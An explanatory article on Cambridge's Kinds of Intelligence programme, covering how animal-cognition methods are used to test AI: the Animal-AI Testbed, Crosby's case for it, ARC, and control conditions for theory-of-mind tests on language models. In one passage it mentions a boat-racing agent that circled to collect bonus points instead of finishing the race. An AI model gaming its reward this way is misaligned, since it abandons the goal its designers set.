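# Using animal cognition research to evaluate AI in Cambridge's Kinds of Intelligence programme

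## Why researchers on animal minds turned to AI

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species acquire, process, store and act on information. Its subjects range from chimpanzees and crows to octopuses and bumblebees. These animals can't explain how they solved a problem, so researchers have to infer their abilities from their behaviour. The Kinds of Intelligence programme, a research group at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that people who test AI systems are in much the same position. A program that plays a video game comes with no explanation of its moves. A chatbot can be prompted to explain its answer, but the explanation is more output from the same system and may not match the process that produced the answer.

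Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist who did his doctorate under two of the programme's members, illustrates the difficulty with a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat sprang at the handle of a closed door, hung on with one forepaw, pressed the thumb-latch with the other and pushed at the doorpost with her hind legs until the door opened. She may have understood how the latch worked. Romanes suggested that she had watched people open doors and copied them. She might also have hit on the movements by accident and repeated them because they worked. All these explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different predictions about other doors. A cat that understood latches should manage a slightly different door, while a cat with a fixed routine would probably fail. If she had tied the routine to the door's colour, she might fail even if the same door were repainted.

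The accidental route is a case of associative learning, or learning by strengthening links between cues, actions and rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives two standard examples. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before each meal and came to salivate at the bell alone. A cat shut out of a puzzle box with food inside tries many movements, and those that happen to open the box grow stronger until the cat opens it quickly every time. Neither animal needs to understand why the bell predicts food or why the movements open the box. Because associative learning is found across the animal kingdom, it is the usual alternative to more sophisticated explanations of clever behaviour.

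Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, resembles the learning studied in Pavlov's experiments and the puzzle box because computer scientists originally took inspiration for its methods from research on animal learning. A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that bring reward. It follows a policy, a rule that takes the agent's current input, such as the picture from a virtual camera, and returns an action. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the reward the agent can expect over time. Some agents also learn a model of their world, which predicts what each action will lead to, and can use it to try out actions before taking them, but many have only the policy.

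Suppose a piece of food rolls behind a wall, and an animal walks round the wall and eats it. This suggests that the animal has object permanence, meaning that it treats an object as still existing after it goes out of sight. But the animal would do the same if it had simply learned, by trial and error, to go wherever it last saw food. An artificial agent might learn an even cruder rule, such as steering towards the part of the image where a patch of green disappeared.

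Experimenters separate these explanations by moving the food again after they have hidden it. They put it in one of three containers while the animal watches, swap that container with an empty one, and only then let the animal choose. The old habit now leads to the wrong place. (Even this leaves room for an animal that merely keeps its eyes on the right container, which is why one test rarely settles the matter.)

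An animal can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early studies that concluded that dogs lack object permanence. The experimenter hid a reward in a movable container, carried it behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, but later work found that the container itself distracted them. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

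### What one score leaves out

AI developers usually compare systems by the share of items each gets right on a benchmark, a standard set of test items. Two agents might each find the hidden food in 80 trials out of 100, but one fails when the food stays hidden for a long time, and the other fails whenever the wall is a colour it never met in training. Their scores are identical, but anyone deciding where to use them would want to know which was which. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, argues that AI evaluation in general has this problem, because an average over many items conceals the factors that cause a system to succeed or fail.

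The researchers want to measure capability, an underlying ability that explains success across many situations, rather than the score on one test. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car. From the car's record over many combinations of bends and fog, a tester can estimate separately how well it copes with each, then forecast how it will do on a foggy, winding road it has never driven.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, are a real example. Psychologists test for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Several models correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate. Voudouris points out that the test materials were available online, so the models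 may have been trained on them. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. A newer model may well get the transparent bag right, but nobody could have predicted the older models' failure from their original scores.

*Just aware enough* (2026) summarises José Hernández-Orallo's view that testers can judge a specialised AI system by its task but should judge a more general one by its abilities. The computer scientist's 2017 book, *The Measure of All Minds*, is the programme's main source on this point. A chess program only has to play chess, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a general assistant, so a tester needs some basis for predicting how it will handle jobs that were not on the test.

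### The Kinds of Intelligence programme

Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) reports that a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust funds the Leverhulme Centre, which has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. According to the Leverhulme Centre's *Kinds of intelligence* page, the programme aims to map "the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or a mixture of the two. Its members hope the map will improve predictions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

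Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, directed the programme in its early years, according to a team list from the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, University of Cambridge. Lucy Cheke, an experimental psychologist, later took over. She has adapted for people a memory test first developed for food-hiding birds, according to the OECD's *Lucy Cheke*. Matthew Crosby, then a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial, made the fullest case for testing machines with animal tasks. With Halina, Cheke and others, he developed the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 900 task configurations in a simulated arena. Hernández-Orallo, from the Technical University of Valencia, contributed the theory of measurement. Murray Shanahan, who worked at both Imperial and the AI company DeepMind, had long been interested in common sense and how a machine might acquire it. Voudouris joined as a doctoral student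 of Cheke and Halina, with a thesis called *From Animals to Algorithms*, according to his academic CV (2024).

Writing for the programme, Voudouris says that "we treat AI systems as another kingdom of species". This is best read as advice about method. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six to eight million years ago, which gives researchers some reason to expect shared abilities before running any experiment. Neural networks share no ancestor with any animal, so researchers must, if anything, rely more on experiments when studying them.

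The philosopher Henry Shevlin directed the programme from April 2023 to June 2026, according to *Henry Shevlin CV* (2026), and started work at Google DeepMind in May 2026. CHIA, Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, lists the computer scientist John Burden as co-director, so he appears to lead the programme now. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Burden calls the prevalent methods of evaluating AI "fundamentally inadequate" and recommends the cognitive sciences as a model, because they have long assessed intelligence across species.

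Much of the current work happens in a laboratory called CAPAIBLE, which Cheke and Hernández-Orallo lead. CHIA's *Cognitive AI* page describes two of its projects, Animal AI and a study that matches the capabilities of AI systems to the requirements of human jobs. The group now also gives a good deal of attention to language models. In April 2026 a large team that included researchers from the Centre published a method called ADeLe in *Nature*. It rates each task's demands on 18 dimensions, including attention and reasoning, and builds a profile of a language model from its results on the rated tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the team found that existing benchmarks often test abilities other than the intended ones, and that the profiles accurately predict success on unfamiliar tasks. ADeLe owes more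 to psychometrics, the measurement of human abilities, than to experiments on crows, but it comes from the same dissatisfaction with single scores.

### What animal research offers, and what it gets back

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues explain what AI could gain from research on animal minds. They start from the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle". To understand it, a reader has to know what an object is, how things move through space and how one event causes another. Many animals grasp some of this without any language, so Shanahan and colleagues infer that common sense about the physical world comes before language and supports it. They thought that the AI of 2020 lacked this common sense, and suspected that training on text alone could never fully make up for the lack. They had GPT-3 in mind, and language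 models have improved so much since then that the suspicion needs fresh evidence.

Their argument also depended on a change in technology. By the mid-2010s, researchers had combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, and they could soon place an agent in a simulated 3D world, give it a camera view and reward it for reaching green spheres that stood in for food. Such an agent is in a situation something like an animal's, whereas a digital assistant such as Siri has no body and no desires, so it makes no sense to put it in a maze. Agents trained this way also had well-known weaknesses. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, needed far more practice than a person, could fail after a small change in background colour, and carried nothing over from one game to the next.

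Shanahan and colleagues say that animal research can supply well-understood examples of intelligent behaviour that does not involve language. In the "Aesop's fable" task, for example, birds drop objects into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach. To succeed, a bird must at least recognise unfamiliar objects as things it can pick up, carry and drop.

Animal research also supplies methods of testing. Seed and colleagues gave rooks a transparent tube with food inside and a trap in the floor, so that moving a stick the wrong way lost the food. Once the birds had learned the task, the experimenters rearranged the working parts. A bird that had only associated certain cues with food should now fail, but some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials. Shanahan and colleagues want AI agents to be tested in a similar way. An agent should solve a task it has never practised on the first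 attempt or soon after, without further training. They would like to see an agent trained on a quite different task with hidden objects and then given the standard animal test. They would not be impressed if it learned to find food hidden in one style of container and then coped with another.

Finally, the literature can guide how researchers design the worlds and tasks in which agents learn. To help an agent learn a general idea of a container, they might include shells to crack, lids to unscrew and packets to tear, because each shows in a different way that one solid surface blocks another. Shanahan and colleagues said they did not know whether any existing agent design could learn such an idea, however rich its world.

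Computer models can also help researchers study animal minds. When a psychologist explains a bird's behaviour in words, it can be hard to tell what the explanation predicts. A computer model has to specify each step, so it can serve as an explicit hypothesis about what the animal is doing. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina (2024) call for far more of this modelling in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. Only 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers surveyed said they used computational modelling.

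One example concerns scrub jays, which hide food and often come back later to move it if another jay was watching. A jay may reason that the onlooker remembers the place and means to steal the food, or it may only have learned to associate onlookers with theft. Van der Vaart and colleagues built a simulated bird with neither ability. The presence of other birds raises its stress, which makes it hide and re-hide food more often. It behaved like real birds in the laboratory, which gave researchers a third explanation to test.

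A model can match an animal's behaviour and still be wrong. Brea and colleagues built two models of memory in food-hiding birds. In one, the bird replays past events, and in the other, it links places and times with states such as hunger. Both fitted the laboratory results. Models also leave things out. Baum and colleagues fed a cockatoo's actions at a locked puzzle box into reinforcement learning algorithms to see which learned as the bird did. They reduced the delicate task of removing a metal disc with beak and claws to a single yes-or-no variable. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina accept that critics have a point about such simplifications, and answer that modellers should state what they have simplified and use models alongside experiments and observation.

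### Three claims to keep apart

Enthusiasm for animal tasks can cover three different claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

The boldest claim is that training AI on animal tasks is a good way to build thinking machines. On this view, agents that learn to solve the problems crows and squirrels face will acquire common sense, and more advanced abilities can develop from it. Evidence for this would have to come from agents that became more capable through such training. The progress of language models already casts doubt on the idea that AI must be developed this way.

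The claim that animal tasks are a good measure of machines is a separate one, and it could be true even if nobody ever trained a useful system in a simulated arena. It would be harder to defend if agents often passed the tasks by exploiting quirks of the simulation, or failed them for reasons as irrelevant as the dogs' interest in the container.

Someone who doubts both of those can still hold that the field's rules of inference apply to machines. Under these rules, researchers list the rival explanations for a result, change the test so that those explanations predict different behaviour, and interpret failures as carefully as successes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz apply them to arithmetic in language models. The models did poorly on sums with very large numbers, which suggested that they could not handle numbers. Another explanation was that language models receive text in chunks, and a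 common number such as 100 may be a single chunk while a longer one is split awkwardly into several. When researchers reduced that problem, the models did much better.

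## Crosby's case for testing machines with animal tasks

Matthew Crosby argued in *Building Thinking Machines by Solving Animal Cognition Tasks* that AI researchers had tackled problems in the wrong order. The project's website, Animal-AI, dates the essay to August 2020. Researchers had tried to build machines that could converse or reason in symbols, and had left seeing, moving and handling objects for later. Animals do all of that without language, and Crosby wanted agents that could do the same before researchers moved on to more abstract kinds of thought.

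### From Turing's question to a test

In 1950 Alan Turing decided that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is the man. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes how well it can play this imitation game.

Crosby follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in reading Turing's test as a weak operationalisation, which means it replaces a vague question with a measurable test that is an imperfect sign of the property. For example, we could count a painting as important if it hangs in a gallery with enough visitors. That works well enough until someone sticks their own painting on the gallery wall to make it count as important. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.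 Crosby thinks this has already happened to Turing's test, because entrants to the Loebner Prize, a long-running contest modelled on it, are trying to win the contest rather than build a machine that thinks.

He proposes five criteria for a good replacement. The test must be relevant, so that passing it takes abilities that belong to thinking and few that don't. The imitation game's typed messages help, because the machine need not look human, but they leave out most physical intelligence, and a judge who only exchanges pleasantries isn't testing for thought at all. The test must also be expansive, covering as many aspects of thinking as possible. Checking that a very large number is odd is a relevant test of whether it is prime, but far too many numbers would pass. A judge in the imitation game can ask about anything, so the game can cover an enormous range, but how much it covers depends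 on the judge.

Crosby judges Turing's test weakest on the criterion that it should be solvable by exemplars, things already known to think. If passing requires matching an average person, about half of all people would fail, and no animal could take part.

The last two criteria matter because engineers will build systems to pass the test. The test must be unpredictable, or they can prepare the answers in advance. The imitation game does well on this criterion, as long as nobody can guess the judge's questions. The test must also lead to actionable research by giving people something useful to work on next. Crosby gives the imitation game a mixed verdict on this criterion, since 70 years of Turing's test had inspired plenty of progress in AI but had not produced a thinking machine.

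These marks depend on Crosby's explicit assumption that acting and predicting what will happen next are central to thought in every thinker we know of. Someone who believes that real thought begins with language would score the imitation game higher.

### Turning an animal experiment into a test for AI

Crosby told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that he wanted to test artificial agents as researchers test animals, to find out whether they solve a task through understanding or trial and error. To do this, his team needed an arena simple enough for the agents of the time but rich enough for many kinds of experiment.

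Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe the result in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The agent is a ball in a fenced square 40 times as wide as itself. At each step it receives a picture in coloured pixels from its own viewpoint, along with its speed. It can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or do both at once. It can't grasp anything, but it can push things by rolling into them. Green and yellow balls are food, and both add to the reward, but green food also ends the test. Red balls and red zones reduce the reward and end the test, while orange zones keep reducing it for as long as the agent stays in them. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which stands in for hunger.

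One text file sets the position, size and colour of every object at the start. After that, only the agent and the simulated physics change anything. Experimenters who work with animals often intervene during a test, so the designers had to find substitutes for these interventions. To force a choice, they start the agent on a raised platform that it can roll off but not climb back onto. In one study of fish in a maze with eight arms, experimenters closed off the arms for a while to see whether the delay made the fish forget where they had been. The arena version instead uses a box that starts high in the air and lands in the middle of the maze partway through the test.

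Researchers spent decades removing unwanted cues from particular procedures, and a simulated substitute that only resembles one of them doesn't benefit from that work. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that follows published rodent experiments one by one, notes that the Animal-AI Testbed does not reproduce rodent procedures directly.

Engineers can train an agent for the tests they expect, whereas animals rarely know what test is coming. In machine learning, testers commonly draw the test items from the same source as the training items, which can hide how much an agent's score depends on familiarity. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on simple mazes of a single type. It solved 99% of new mazes of that type, 78% of slightly larger ones and 41% of circular ones. Most of its advantage over a second agent, which had practised only with scattered walls and had never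 seen a maze, came from familiarity with one kind of maze. The second agent solved 64% of the simple mazes and 39% of the circular ones, almost as many circular mazes as the first agent.

Crosby's answer was to give entrants to the 2019 competition the arena, all its objects and a description of the abilities under test, but hide the test layouts. Entrants could build any training layouts they liked. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*).

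The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks, divided into ten levels of 30. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels. Each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position, which makes 900 configurations. An agent passes if its total reward reaches a set threshold, which usually requires it to collect as much food as possible within the time limit.

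| Level | Name | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food retrieval | Food in an open arena |
| 2 | Preferences | Better or worse food, or food now against more food later |
| 3 | Static obstacles | Food behind walls, ramps and other objects |
| 4 | Avoidance | Food close to things that cost reward |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning and support | Food that the agent must locate by elimination, or that rests on other objects |
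| 6 | Generalisation | Earlier kinds of task with altered features, such as new colours |
| 7 | Internal modelling | Earlier kinds of task in which the lights go out |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | Food that moves out of sight |
| 9 | Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choices between different amounts of food |
| 10 | Causal reasoning | Food that the agent can get only by moving another object |

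Researchers can start with the easy levels and also use them to interpret results on the hard ones. Crosby suggests that if an agent climbs several ramps in a row to reach food but can't climb a single ramp in a simpler task, it probably passed the harder task by luck.

### Two tasks worked through

The delayed-gratification tasks come from experiments in which great apes held off taking a bowl of food while someone slowly added more to it. In the arena, a green ball sits within easy reach beneath a set of rails, and yellow balls roll slowly down the rails. An agent that simply heads for the nearest food fails, because taking the green ball first ends the test. To pass, the agent has to predict that the yellow food will arrive, wait for it, eat it, and only then take the green ball.

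Crosby admits that someone who had seen the task could find a way to pass it without foresight, but thinks this would be nearly impossible while the task was secret. That seems too confident. Under the published rules, green food ends a test and yellow food does not, so a sensible trainer might teach an agent to leave green food alone whenever yellow food is in view. If the agent can see the yellow balls on the rails, that habit might be enough to pass. A control condition could send the yellow balls somewhere out of reach. An agent that predicted their path should then take the green ball immediately, while one with the habit would keep waiting.

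The box bridge is harder to pass by accident. It derives from Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which chimpanzees moved boxes to reach bananas hanging overhead. The agent sees food it can't reach, a ramp that doesn't yet lead there and a box. It must work out that the ramp would be useful if the box were in the right place, predict where the box will go when pushed, and then push it there and cross it before time runs out. Steering towards the food doesn't help, and neither does a general tendency to seek out ramps, which the winner of the 2019 competition had because its maker had rewarded it for gaining height. Crosby accepts that training an agent to pass the task would be fairly easy if the task were known in advance.

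### Objections and replies

Most of the objections Crosby considers are about what the testbed leaves out, starting with language. He agrees that some thoughts need language, but his question is whether machines can think at all, and a machine that could think about the physical world would show that they can. He also believes that language probably depends on physical understanding, at least in the thinkers we know.

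The testbed has no social tasks and none that require the agent to learn during the test. Crosby replies that the tests were already very hard and that their scope had to be limited somewhere. Familiar objects can still combine in unfamiliar ways, as when six walls form a ramp. He defends the agent's minimal body on similar grounds, saying that a more complicated one would have made even the easy tasks too hard. He also thinks that what an agent can do to its surroundings matters more than its shape. Beyret and colleagues planned to add other agents and learning during the test later. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) still describes an arena with a single agent.

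Others hold that human thought differs in kind from anything animals do, so passing any number of animal tasks would not demonstrate it. Crosby says he is borrowing the ideas behind the experiments and needs no particular conclusion about the animals. He also requires a single agent to pass all the tasks, which no species has been shown to do. He points out that even researchers who see a deep gap between humans and animals accept that evolution crossed it in small steps. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because engineers don't have to follow the route evolution took. Crosby answers the complaint that his account is biocentric, meaning that it takes living things as the standard, by saying that he is not offering a general test of intelligence. He expects people to recognise thought only in systems whose behaviour they can interpret as purposeful.

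Crosby concedes the objection from Goodhart's law. The organisers published all 900 configurations after the competition, and he says the published set is no longer a good measure. A new hidden set was planned for 2021.

No new hidden tests appear to have been released. The news log on Animal-AI, which runs to February 2025, mentions new versions, papers and staff, but no such tests. Ecosyste.ms' *Animal-AI 3*, a copy of the project's code page, lists only the original 900 tasks and some demonstrations. Voudouris and colleagues were still using the original 900, and they trained two agents on one variant of every task before testing them on all three. Researchers have since built many more tasks, including over 12,000 on object permanence, but these are public too. By Crosby's own standard, the testbed has therefore lacked one of its five essential qualities since 2020. The task files may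 even be in a language model's training data.

### Chollet's rival test

Crosby thought the best existing alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC also used hidden puzzles, and the best entry in its first competition solved about 20% of them. That program searched through combinations of 142 transformations that its maker had compiled by hand. Crosby took this as a sign that a machine might solve the puzzles in a way quite unlike human thinking. He was less sure that this could happen with the Animal-AI tasks.

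ARC now has three versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, tests solvers in unfamiliar interactive environments they haven't been specifically trained on, which is closer to what Crosby wanted. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when it was released in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third by 17 November.

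Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were due to the test conditions. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes running its model GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. The model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. Crosby had read low scores on ARC and on his own testbed as evidence that AI had a long way to go, but ARC's history suggests that a low score is a poor guide to how long progress will take.

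### What a perfect score would show

Crosby says that an agent that passed every task would have to count as a thinking machine. This claim is too strong for a weak operationalisation. He introduced the test as an imperfect sign of thinking, open to false positives, so an agent could pass every task without thinking.

The breadth of the testbed helps, because an agent that finds hidden food, remembers where it has been, counts and chooses the right tool is unlikely to be relying on a single strategy. But every task has the same physics and the same few kinds of object, and even the hidden tests introduced no new ones. With enough practice, an agent might learn an excellent model of this arena and still fail outside it. Beyret and colleagues observe that abilities found together in animals may occur separately in AI. An agent that passes a test of object permanence may have no other abilities,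 while a crow that passes also has to keep track of rivals, predators and its own food stores.

A perfect score on new hidden tests would therefore be strong evidence of flexible physical reasoning in this arena. To support a conclusion about physical reasoning more generally, the same agent would have to cope with new objects, a different body or another simulator without retraining.

### What language models did to the argument

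Crosby argued for changing direction because 70 years of starting from language and abstract reasoning had failed, and it was time to start from the abilities tested in animals instead. This was reasonable in the summer of 2020, but it looks weak now, because AI has since advanced without anyone first having to build an agent that could solve the box bridge task. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed.

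These systems no longer learn from text alone. Many also take in images, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to carry out tasks. This counts against the idea that text is sufficient, as a defender of Crosby could point out, but it doesn't support Crosby's order of work, because developers began with language and added perception and action afterwards.

Another defence is that language models still lack the common sense of a crow. When Mecattaf and colleagues had three 2024 models control the arena's agent, children did much better. But the models had to steer by writing short scripts and saw only one picture after each script, so some of their failures came from trouble with steering. Those models are also several generations old, so their scores don't show how 2026 models would perform.

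A defender could also deny that language models think, whatever they achieve. Crosby can't easily use this reply, because he set that question aside in favour of a practical test that would move research forward. He did, however, distinguish thinking machines from artificial general intelligence, and said it was unclear whether the path to artificial general intelligence went through his testbed.

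The weakened part of Crosby's case is the claim that animal tasks are a good route to building thinking machines. There is little support left for treating them as a necessary first stage or as the best bet for AI as a whole, but they may still help with particular weaknesses. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training samples to teach video-generating models that objects persist and are solid, and the model they trained on them led its category. These models learn from video, not by foraging in an arena, and the training adds to what they have already learned.

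The success of language models does not weaken the claim that animal tasks are a good measure of machines. The published answers and the narrowness of the arena do threaten that claim, but new hidden tests could solve much of both problems. The claim that animal cognition research's rules of inference apply to machines never depended on how the machines were built. An experimenter has more rival explanations to rule out with a system trained on a large share of what people have written, possibly including the tests, than with a crow.

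## How to infer an ability from behaviour

Researchers who study animal minds first define an ability precisely enough to predict how an animal with that ability would behave. They then list other explanations for the same behaviour and design control conditions, which are changed versions of the test, to tell these explanations apart. They study errors as closely as successes. The procedure does not require a living subject, so it can also be applied to AI systems.

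### A worked example

Suppose an agent watches food roll behind a wall, then goes round the wall and eats it. The Animal-AI Testbed has similar tasks. The experimenter wants to know whether the agent has object permanence and was tracking the hidden food. But the agent may simply go to the nearest wall, or it may have learned to head for blue because the food was usually behind blue walls in training. If there is only one wall and it is blue, all three explanations predict success.

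| Layout | If the agent tracks hidden food | If it goes to the nearest wall | If it follows blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue wall, with food rolling behind it | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Two grey walls, with food rolling behind the farther one | Farther wall | Nearer wall | No preference |
| A blue and a grey wall at the same distance, with food rolling behind the grey one | Grey wall | No preference | Blue wall |
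| A grey wall nearby and a blue wall farther off, with no food shown | No preference | Grey wall | Blue wall |

The two grey walls distinguish tracking from the nearest-wall rule. The walls at equal distance distinguish tracking from the colour cue, and the layout without food distinguishes the colour cue from the nearest-wall rule. An agent choosing at random between two walls would be right half the time, so the experimenter needs repeated trials. Such an agent would make ten correct choices in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average. The experimenter should also vary the starting positions, because an agent with a fixed policy may otherwise repeat the same run.

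An agent that always chose correctly might still be steering towards the patch of the image where the food disappeared. The experimenter could test this by adding a barrier that forces the agent to turn away from that spot on its way there. An agent that relies on what is in view should then lose its way, while one that remembers the food should come back to it.

Experimenters also need a control for failure. They could make the wall transparent, so that the food stays in view. If the agent still can't reach it, the problem is probably steering, and its earlier failures are no evidence against object permanence. The pattern of errors can also suggest a cause. An agent that mostly goes to blue walls when it makes a mistake may be following a colour cue, while mistakes that become more common the longer the food stays hidden suggest that the agent tracks the food but forgets.

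### Crediting too much

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their 2025 paper, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn against over-attribution with the story of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. When his owner said or wrote out a sum, Hans tapped the answer with his hoof, but the owner was giving him subtle cues without realising it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this with a simple control. He had someone who didn't know the answer ask the question, and Hans then usually got it wrong.

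Nobody ran controls on Romanes's door-opening cat. Voudouris, writing on the programme's blog, points out that a cat who learned by imitation would have needed people to copy. An experimenter could therefore test cats that had never seen anyone work a latch. If one opened the door in the same way, imitation could not explain it. A new kind of latch and a coat of paint would test the other explanations.

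Ullman (2023) did run controls, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had given GPT-3.5 a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the model completed a sentence about what Sam believed was in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman changed the story so that the label should no longer have misled Sam. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

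The answers were also unstable. When the model instead completed a sentence about the food Sam was delighted to find, popcorn was the more likely completion for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported the opposite, then traced the difference to an extra space in his text.

In another classic story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. John should look in the basket. A model might get this right because it has seen many such stories and learned that people look where the object no longer is. Ullman tested this explanation by asking where Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket.

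Ullman argues that a failure like this should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, he would conclude that it had memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. His argument is persuasive when the error reveals the method, as it does in Mark's case. A person who knows how to multiply might also get 213 × 261 wrong, but would probably come close.

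Later models do much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's stories in case newer models had trained on the originals. One story has a see-through shoebox full of toys with "nike shoes" on the label. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1, all of which reasoned before answering, got full marks on it. Claude got half marks with its reasoning switched off. The researchers think that reasoning made the models better at finding answers they were already capable of finding, and doubt that it gave them a new kind of ability.

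Nearly every model failed two of the new stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it to the top of a suitcase while he is out. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower when he comes back, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because they could not picture the scene. Claude may also have been misled by familiarity with the usual version, since it described the story in its written reasoning as a classic false belief task.

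But the story may be at fault. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room, and the new version leaves this out. A sensible reader could therefore think the question is about where Adu will look first. The obvious control is to give the same stories to people.

Other tests support the view that the newer models are better at this. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 consistently gave a probability of about 100% to the container where a character would wrongly expect to find an object. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested six models and a group of people on 600 tasks each, in which they had to plan and act so that others came to hold particular beliefs. The newest generation of models, which included GPT-5, did better than the people on tasks involving false beliefs. OpenAI has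 since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, so Ullman's results no longer describe what language models can do, but they are still evidence about how to test them.

### Crediting too little

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz's main example of the opposite mistake is the dogs that seemed to lack object permanence because the moving container distracted them. The paper cites later research that found a moving container like this made dogs do worse even when they could see where the reward went. Like the transparent wall in the invented example, this result shows that something other than the reward being hidden made the task harder for the dogs.

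Their example from AI is that language models have trouble with sums when large numbers are split into awkward chunks. If a system splits 1234567 into threes from the left, the model gets 123, 456 and 7. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which correspond to millions, thousands and units, as commas would. This can greatly improve a model's sums. Since the change affects only how the number is presented, the earlier errors can't have been due entirely to an inability to add.

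Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* that sceptics also go wrong by comparing machines with an inflated picture of human performance, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. This bias had already distorted research on apes, where experimenters compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas.

Critics often say that neural networks need vastly more examples than a child does. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a new toy gives a baby views from many angles, which its brain may replay during sleep. He thinks this might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples, though he admits it is hard to know how to count. Critics also point to a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles to collect bonus points. Buckner compares it with people who played the video game *Fallout 4* for twelve hours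 at a stretch, building and dismantling statues for small rewards, and nobody concludes that those players failed to understand the game.

Removing an unfair comparison takes away one reason to deny that a machine has an ability, but it doesn't show that the machine has it. Buckner says he is not trying to prove a deep similarity between neural networks and human minds.

Buckner disagrees most clearly with Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz about programs that identify objects in photographs. These programs can be as accurate as people, yet a change too small for a person to notice can make them misidentify an object. In a well-known example, a program labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99% confidence. Voudouris and colleagues treat such errors as a modern case of Clever Hans, arguing that the programs rely on superficial textures and patterns. They cite a study by Ilyas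 and colleagues, but Buckner uses the same study to support nearly the opposite view. It found that the features behind such errors also help programs classify ordinary new photographs, so he argues that the programs may be detecting real regularities that people can't see.

The programs don't recognise objects as people do, so it is a mistake to call their ability human-like. But they do have a real ability to classify photographs, even if it fails under conditions that wouldn't trouble a person. Their cues keep working on photographs they have never seen, whereas Hans's cue was useless whenever the questioner didn't know the answer.

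### Whether the simpler explanation wins by default

When the evidence is unclear, many researchers default to the simpler explanation and call it the null hypothesis. Halina explains why this can mislead in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In statistics, the null hypothesis is that the factor under study made no difference. In a study of whether approaching cars affect when crows drop nuts on the road, the null is that any difference comes from other things, such as the time of day. The statistical method requires researchers to reject the null before claiming an effect.

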